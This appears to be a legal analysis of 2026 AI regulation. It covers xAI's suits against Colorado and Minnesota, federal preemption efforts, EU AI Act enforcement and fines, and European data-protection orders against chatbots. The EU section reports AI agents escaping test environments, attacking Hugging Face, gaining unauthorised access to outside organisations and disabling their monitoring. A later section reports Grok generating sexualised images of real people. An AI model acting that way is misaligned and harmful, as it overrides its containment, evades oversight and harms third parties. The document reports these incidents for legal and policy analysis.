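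xAI sued on 9 April. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its four claims. Under the First Amendment, xAI argued that Colorado would force it to change what Grok says to fit the state's view of fairness, by "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" the model, and that the disclosure duties were compelled speech. This seems weaker here than in the dispute over training data. A recommendation to refuse somebody a loan consists of words, but so does a sign that turns away applicants of one race, and anti-discrimination law has always applied to the sign.

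xAI's commerce claim was that the law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and that xAI might have to retrain its models for the whole country. After *Ross*, the reach of the law is not enough by itself. The cost of retraining is a more serious burden than anything in SB 53, but xAI would have had to show that customers really use Grok for the decisions the law covered.

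The company also argued that terms such as "high-risk" and "reasonable care" were too vague. The argument about "reasonable care" was weak because courts have applied that term in negligence cases for more than a century. Finally, the company challenged an exemption for systems that promote diversity on equal protection grounds, which is the claim the Justice Department took up.

The department moved to intervene on 24 April, and the court agreed, making the United States a party to the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI. The department's press statement did not mention the Task Force, as Cooper and colleagues observe, so it is not certain that the Task Force was behind the move.

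### The equal-protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". The Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado violated this rule by both compelling and permitting companies to discriminate. The court paused the case before Colorado had to respond, so the answers below are ones the state could give but has not filed.

The compulsion argument rests on the premise that SB 24-205 makes a company liable for unintentional differences between groups on the basis of "statistics alone". Colorado can answer that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers only "unlawful" differences, and that the duty was to take reasonable care over known or foreseeable risks. On that reading, a company that took such care would not be liable just because its results differed between groups.

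The department then claims that a company can remove such differences only by adjusting its model with race or sex in mind. Suppose a hiring model chooses 70 men and 30 women from equally qualified pools of the same size. The developer finds that the model penalises employment gaps, which do not predict performance, and removes that factor. The split becomes 58 to 42. The same rule still applies to every applicant, and the model is arguably more accurate. If the developer instead added points to every woman's score until the split was 50–50, it would be treating individuals differently because of their sex. The department's argument fits the second approach well, but Colorado's law did not require equal numbers.

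The department can reply that even the developer who removed the factor looked for it because of who was losing out. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates would have been promoted. But that case rested on a federal employment statute, and New Haven acted after people had taken the exam. Changing a test beforehand to make it fairer to everyone is easier to defend.

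The department then argues that jobs and university places are zero-sum, so helping one group means deliberately harming another, and a state that requires this must meet the very demanding standard courts apply to racial classifications. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions makes that standard hard to satisfy. Colorado's best response is that it didn't require any classification, and that a company using quotas out of caution would be making its own choice. That response would be weaker if quotas were the only safe way to comply.

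If requiring companies to avoid unjustified disparities is unconstitutional, a federal employment rule is in danger too. The Supreme Court read the Civil Rights Act in 1971 to prohibit some unintentional discrimination in employment, and Congress confirmed that rule in 1991. A trial judge would be reluctant to accept an argument that threatens it. The Supreme Court might be less reluctant, since Justice Antonin Scalia questioned whether the rule was constitutional in the New Haven case.

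The department's claim that the law permits some discrimination has firmer support in the text. Under SB 24-205, using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as discrimination. The department argued that a state cannot forbid discrimination while allowing the kind it favors. Colorado could answer that expanding a pool may mean only advertising a job more widely, and that other laws against discrimination would still apply.

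Even winning on this point might not have helped xAI much, because a court can often cure unequal treatment by striking the exemption and leaving the rest of the statute in force. xAI would then have faced a slightly stricter law than the one it sued over.

### Why the department did not argue preemption

The department claimed that Colorado had violated the Constitution directly. It did not argue that federal law preempted the state's law or that the state's law burdened interstate commerce, although the executive order lists those two grounds first.

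The obvious reason for not claiming preemption is that there is no federal AI statute. A narrow preemption claim may have been possible, because federal employment law overrides state laws that require or permit employers to discriminate unlawfully. But such a claim would not have covered loans or school admissions, and it would have drawn attention to the federal rule against unintentional discrimination.

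Procedure probably mattered as well. The federal government generally cannot sue over violations of other people's Fourteenth Amendment rights unless a statute allows it. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join an existing equal-protection case about race, sex, religion or national origin if the Attorney General certifies that the case is "of general public importance". xAI had included such a claim, so the Justice Department could use this provision to join the case.

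The argument also suited the administration politically. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly complained on X about altering truthful output, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department's choice of argument limits the case's relevance to other state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not address race or sex, so the department would need a different legal theory to challenge them, and the theories in the executive order look weak until Congress acts.

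### How Colorado's law disappeared before a ruling

On 27 April, soon after the department joined the case, a magistrate judge paused it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The parties had asked for the pause because the legislature might change the law. Weiser may not investigate or prosecute any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts rules to implement the law. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

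Weiser had agreed to pause enforcement of the Colorado law, and the judge did not consider whether it was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* is therefore misleading when it describes the pause as a federal court blocking enforcement.

On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also Weiser's deadline for adopting the rules. If he adopts them that day, xAI has until 29 January to ask for an injunction. Companies could therefore break the law for weeks, and more likely months, after it takes effect without risking a state penalty.

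The privacy group EPIC notes that the replacement drops many of the disputed provisions, so some or all of the claims may be moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The Justice Department's claims look most vulnerable because they concerned the old law's duty to prevent disparities and its exemption. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the new disclosure duties. The legal news site LawFuel described the suit as technically active after the replacement.

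Polis and Weiser had wanted to change the law long before April, and the legislature was facing the June start date anyway, so the repeal can't be credited to the lawsuit alone. The suit probably added pressure and gave the state a convenient reason to wait.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

xAI's next target was a Minnesota law, HF 1606, against tools that turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude. The operator of a website or app is liable if a user manages to make such an image, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful speech.

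The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August. Unlike intervention, a statement of interest only informs the judge of the government's views. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on the injunction, but argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

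States often add to federal protections, and they may do so unless Congress meant its own rules to be the limit. The main federal statute on nonconsensual intimate images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, punishes people who publish them and requires platforms to remove them on request. A state ban on the tools that generate such images can operate alongside it.

The filing is also surprising because the executive order directs White House advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws, and Minnesota says it passed its law partly because of child sexual abuse material. That exception binds only those drafting federal legislation, so the department did not break the order. But the filing suggests that the exception protects states less than they might have assumed.

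Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he relied mainly on the company's delay of about three months after the law passed and on the lack of irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state.

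On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order is a good sign for xAI, but the court did not rule that the law is unconstitutional, and the order gives little evidence of whether the Justice Department's filing made a difference.

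### Congress, the attorneys general and the developers

Congress could settle most of this by expressly preempting state AI laws, and it has tried several times. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt that November, a few weeks before Trump signed the order.

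The most developed proposal from 2026 is a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

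That wording would very likely suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers because of the models they train. Colorado's new law is more likely to survive because it regulates how businesses use AI. The suits over ChatGPT's safety claims would probably continue because they rest on consumer laws that apply to every industry. It is less clear whether the ban would cover California's nuisance suit. The suit relies on a general law, but the state is using that law against the way OpenAI develops its models, and OpenAI would surely argue that the ban applies.

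Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick path to doing so. No general AI statute had passed by early December, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

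State attorneys general are among the main opponents of preemption. EPIC reports that forty of them, from both parties, opposed the ten-year moratorium. Weiser was one of them, despite his doubts about his own state's law, while Polis supported the moratorium. Most of the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, so a president who wants states to leave AI companies alone will meet resistance in his own party. The order has not deterred legislatures much. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws.

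Developers are divided over state AI laws, and some have changed their position. xAI has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, but by August 2026 it was asking California to toughen SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei argued publicly in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was too blunt without a federal plan to replace them.

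## European investigations under the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general AI statute. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or fine them, according to Tech Policy Press. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

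### From questions to orders

| Power | Condition for using it | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | It must answer, within a stated deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | It must give access, but the Office must state its reasons |
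| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" | It can offer commitments during a dialogue, if the Office opens one |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | It can challenge the measure in court |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | It can answer the preliminary findings, then go to court |

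Before the first four steps, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which a company can explain how it tests its models and what safeguards it uses. The Office doesn't have to open one, even if the company asks.

A request for information can cover the documentation that the Act requires and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but under Article 91 the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. In a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents but cannot force a company to admit a breach. The same limit would probably apply to requests under the AI Act.

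The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. If it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model without sending questions first, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work, and it may need them. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU hoped to have more capacity for evaluating models by 2027.

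The European Commission can fine a company that ignores a "request" under Article 93. In the Commission's text, the power to demand compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not to Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate a model before it could make a developer improve the containment of its agents. The text sets no such condition on restricting or recalling a model, but EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and a recall would be hard to justify without some evidence about the model.

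The Commission has stronger enforcement powers over a product such as ChatGPT than over the model behind it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, give them no power to search an office. The systemic-risk duties apply to models, so the Office would need a reason connected with a product before it could use its inspection powers.

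### Working out the maximum fine

Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The fixed maximum of €15 million applies to companies with an annual turnover below €500 million, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%. Elsewhere in the Act, the maximum for small companies is the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate.

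The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. In competition cases, that means the year before the decision. If the same applies here, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company rises the longer the investigation takes. If the turnover in the example doubled to €40 billion before the Commission decided, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

The same cap applies whether a developer breaches the Act's main duties, gives a misleading answer, refuses access or fails to carry out a measure. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Negligence is enough, so a developer that overlooked signs of an escaping agent could be liable without intending harm.

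### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to send questions to more than 30 developers in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published on 26 August. The Commission did not name the developers. Virkkunen said the requests left out some developers the Commission had already held close talks with, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

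Specific incidents during the summer prompted the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Constantin reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

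The Commission also asked whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations. When Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations were close, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The Commission had not announced an investigation by 6 December, the date of Stanciuc's article.

Articles 91 to 93 do not describe a formal investigation as a separate stage, and the Commission does not need to open one before asking more questions. Opening one would probably signal that the Commission is seriously considering a fine or an order, but it would not be a finding that either company had broken the law.

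### Whether the Act covers testing

Lawyers had noticed the main problem, whether the Act applies during development, long before any agent escaped. In April 2025 LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed it among the doubts about an "opaque legal text". The companies' argument starts from Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

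The exclusion applies even if the developer plans to sell the model. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so it is much less useful to a company that sells models.

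The companies' next premise is that the incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market. Euronews described them this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But The Next Web reported in July that one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, which it called OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, Article 2(8) would not clearly exempt further tests of it. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a different version, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, treat versions that a developer derives from the same large training run as one model. Whether the exemption applies could therefore depend on each model's exact training and release history.

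The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission probably cannot rely on that exclusion just because an agent reached the internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment, so their accidental access to the internet is hard to describe as a trial of that kind.

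A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Scannell said the Act's drafters "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing".

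Scannell has the stronger argument. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a rule about escapes, but under Article 2(8) the exemption ends when a developer releases a model or puts it into service, and the article does not mention effects on the market. A model that escapes has not been released or put into service in any ordinary sense.

The Commission's stronger argument relies on the systemic-risk duties. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Recital 110 adds that such risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among them, and the summer's incidents involved both. Article 92 also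 allows the AI Office to ask about "internal testing of the model" and internal safeguards, which suggests that activity inside a laboratory falls within the Office's remit.

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that it must finish the assessment before release, but that the Act does not regulate each test along the way. Virkkunen's statement in July that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market can be read this way. On this reading, a company would not owe the duty for a model it never releases. The word "development" in Article 55 would still have a purpose, because a mistake in training can cause a risk that appears only after release.

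Both readings are possible, and no EU court has ruled on which is correct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it investigated how OpenAI and Anthropic manage risks from models they already sell in Europe, using the escapes as evidence that their methods are inadequate, than if it tried to punish the tests themselves. People familiar with the plans described a similar approach to Bloomberg, saying the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to connect a failure in the laboratory to a model on the market, which may be easy if the company uses the same methods and staff for both.

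Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence, and the courts apply that principle to competition fines. OpenAI could argue that the Act did not allow any fine in July. The Commission's best answer would be that inadequate risk management is a continuing breach, but it would then need evidence from after 2 August. OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring might provide some. The objection would not prevent the Commission from asking questions or ordering a company to reduce a present risk.

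### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties on systemic risk in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to write a risk framework, set the levels of risk they will accept and report serious incidents. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved.

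Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The Commission cannot fine Meta for refusing, but Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that do not sign should expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

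A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find a breach because, under the European Union's July amendment, codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. Under the original Act, approval could have given the code general validity across the EU, including for companies that had not signed.

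The code also affects the dispute over testing. Signatories agreed to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, so OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that the Commission has no interest in that stage. However, a voluntary commitment cannot bring testing under the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it, and Article 101 allows fines for breaking the Act, not the code.

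Signing a code of practice may still reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets the amount. The Act does not specify how. A company that signed and made a serious effort to keep its commitments has a good case for a reduction, but one that signed and then ignored them might get no reduction, or even a larger fine, since it knew what the Commission expected.

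### Challenging a decision in the EU courts

A company can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a Commission decision. It normally has two months to file, plus ten days to allow for distance from the court. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

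Judges usually defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical assessments, such as whether a test environment was secure enough, but they interpret legislation for themselves. They would therefore fully review the companies' argument about Article 2(8), and the Commission's guidelines would not settle it.

It is harder for a company to challenge an investigation in court before the Commission makes a final decision. In 1981 the Court of Justice dismissed IBM's challenge to the Commission's statement of objections in a competition investigation, because the statement was only a preparatory step. If OpenAI sued over the opening of an investigation or over preliminary findings, its case would probably be dismissed for the same reason.

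It is less certain whether a developer can challenge a request for information in court. For AI products, the amended Act distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a formal decision, which it can challenge in court. Article 91 does not make this distinction for models. It obliges the company to answer and does not mention a right to sue. A developer could reasonably argue that a demand backed by a fine must be open to challenge, because otherwise it would have to refuse and risk the fine to find out whether the Commission was entitled to ask.

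Challenging a Commission decision in court does not suspend it. This is seldom a serious problem for fines, because the Commission generally accepts a bank guarantee while the case continues. An order to withdraw a model takes effect immediately, so the company would have to ask the court's president for interim relief. It would need a reasonable case and proof that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. EU judges seldom treat lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large developer might do better by arguing that its customers would switch to competitors and not come back.

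The proceedings can be very slow. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. The General Court upheld the decision in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024, fifteen years after the original decision. A case about a model that escaped in 2026 could easily outlast the model's commercial life, though a ruling on Article 2(8) would still matter for later models.

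### Objections from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed European regulation of American technology companies since it took office. Vice-President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That month, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that single out American companies. The US mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including Mistral and the software maker SAP, that could face restrictions or fees in the United States if the EU continued to treat American firms unfairly.

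Most of these objections were about the EU's digital rules as a whole, and they came before the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics argue that rules for the largest companies fall mostly on Americans, even if the wording is neutral. This is partly true, since most developers that could owe a fine of hundreds of millions of euros are American. But the thresholds depend on computing power and turnover, wherever the company is based, and the Commission's August questions also went to companies in Europe and Asia.

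This inquiry is especially hard to present as protectionism because California is suing OpenAI over the same attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly looking into safety incidents at both companies. A US official could still object to the size of a European fine, or to a European regulator deciding how a San Francisco laboratory should run its tests.

An EU court would not consider a threat of tariffs, because it is not a legal defence. The threat could have more influence on the Commission before a case reaches court, because the Act says that the Commission "may" impose a fine and lets it choose which cases to pursue. If the Commission quietly dropped the inquiry under pressure, neither company would have a reason to sue, and outsiders would be unlikely to get a court to order it to continue.

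## Data-protection and online-safety orders against chatbots

Data-protection authorities acted against chatbots more than three years before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

The Garante could rely on an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018 and covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, much of it about real people, so they process personal data even if they have no interest in any particular person. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) wrote that the order had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through its privacy rules.

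An authority can also ban processing before it has finished investigating. In Italy the Garante's president can do this alone in an emergency, but the order lapses unless the four-member board confirms it within a month. The board confirmed the OpenAI order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order had already been in force for about a week, because it took effect when OpenAI received it, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

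### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. But La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reports that the Garante's main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages.

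The order restricted only data processing, but ChatGPT could not run in Italy without it, so OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, asked users to confirm their age and created a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

The investigation went on for another year and a half. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, which it announced that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the alleged breaches: training models without a legal basis, giving people too little information, failing to verify ages, not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, and not running an information campaign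 that the Garante had ordered. The decision also required a new six-month campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

The court held that the Garante no longer had the power to fine OpenAI, and did not decide whether the company had broken privacy law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of that establishment. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024 and became the lead authority, more than eight months before the Garante's decision.

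The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches already complete by that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. The court added that the Garante's approach would require an authority to determine what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it had jurisdiction.

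The court's rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company change its regulator mid-case. Under that rule, the Garante, which opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, would have had less than three weeks to hear OpenAI's defence and decide. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach. That is weak evidence of a plan to escape Italy, because the Garante had not yet issued its first order, and the court made no finding about motive. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland, which suggests that the Garante's reading was unusual.

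The judgment left the alleged breaches for the DPC to examine. In an emergency, any national authority can still order provisional measures for up to three months, so Italy could probably block ChatGPT again if it had an urgent reason, even though it could not fine OpenAI.

### DeepSeek and developers outside the EU

A developer with no establishment in the EU has no lead data-protection authority, so any member state's authority can act against it directly. In 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it.

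On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot which personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's position was weak. The GDPR applies to a company anywhere in the world if it intends to offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free. DeepSeek had offered its app in Italian app stores, which is fairly good evidence of that intention. Having a website that people in the EU can open would not be enough on its own.

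The Garante had more trouble enforcing the order than justifying it, because it cannot easily collect money from a company whose staff and assets are in China. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores by the day before the order, but removing an app does not stop people who have already installed it or who use the website. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner tried to put pressure on the distributors by reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent users' data to China.

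DeepSeek was later more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which closed a consumer-protection case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly about false answers. Those commitments are hard to reconcile with its claim that it did not operate in Italy.

The Garante has used the same emergency power against a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app for making fake nude images, according to Garante Privacy (2026).

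### Whether developers may train on personal data

Every use of personal data needs one of the legal bases listed in the GDPR. One is consent, but a developer cannot ask everyone who has appeared on a web page, so most rely on "legitimate interests". The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains that the developer must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people affected, particularly children.

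xAI's Grok is a good example. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train it, as the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced. X can argue that the posts were already public and that users can opt out. A critic can answer that somebody who posted about an illness in 2015 did not expect to train a chatbot, and that removing one person's data from a finished model is very difficult. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said legitimate interests could be a valid basis for training, but left authorities to judge each case. A year later the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make the point clearer, which would help developers.

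Private messages are a much easier case. AI agents can now read a user's email, including messages from people who do not know an agent is involved. Several companies planned to train on what their agents found there. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that the companies had promised not to do it. In November, X had suspended training on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

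The DPC obtained these promises through talks, without a fine or a formal decision. The talks were quick and stopped the training before much of it had happened. But no court has tested the DPC's view of the law, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies are keeping their promises.

### False statements about real people

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections. A language model often cannot meet this standard, because it generates likely text instead of looking up stored facts. In March 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison, but included his real home town and the correct number of children.

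OpenAI can reply that it warns users about mistakes, and that newer versions of ChatGPT search the web and no longer repeat the story. Such warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim in Georgia, but they should matter less here, since the GDPR's accuracy rule has no exception for data that comes with a disclaimer. The remedy is a harder problem, because filtering what a chatbot says about one person may leave the false association in the model, and blocking the person's name also blocks true statements about them.

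The Italian case has not settled the question either. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) gives inaccuracy as one of the reasons for the 2023 order, but ADVANT Nctm's list of the breaches behind the fine does not include it.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so and posted the results publicly. Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe* puts the total at 3 million images of women and girls in 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse material. Both numbers are estimates that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample. The 23,000 figure counts sexualised images that appeared to show children, some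 of which may not have met the legal definition of abuse material.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then authorities on three continents had acted.

| Authority | Legal basis | Action in 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Ministerial rules on prohibited content in online services | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Lifted the block, with conditions, on 1 February |
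| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Lifted the block on 23 January |
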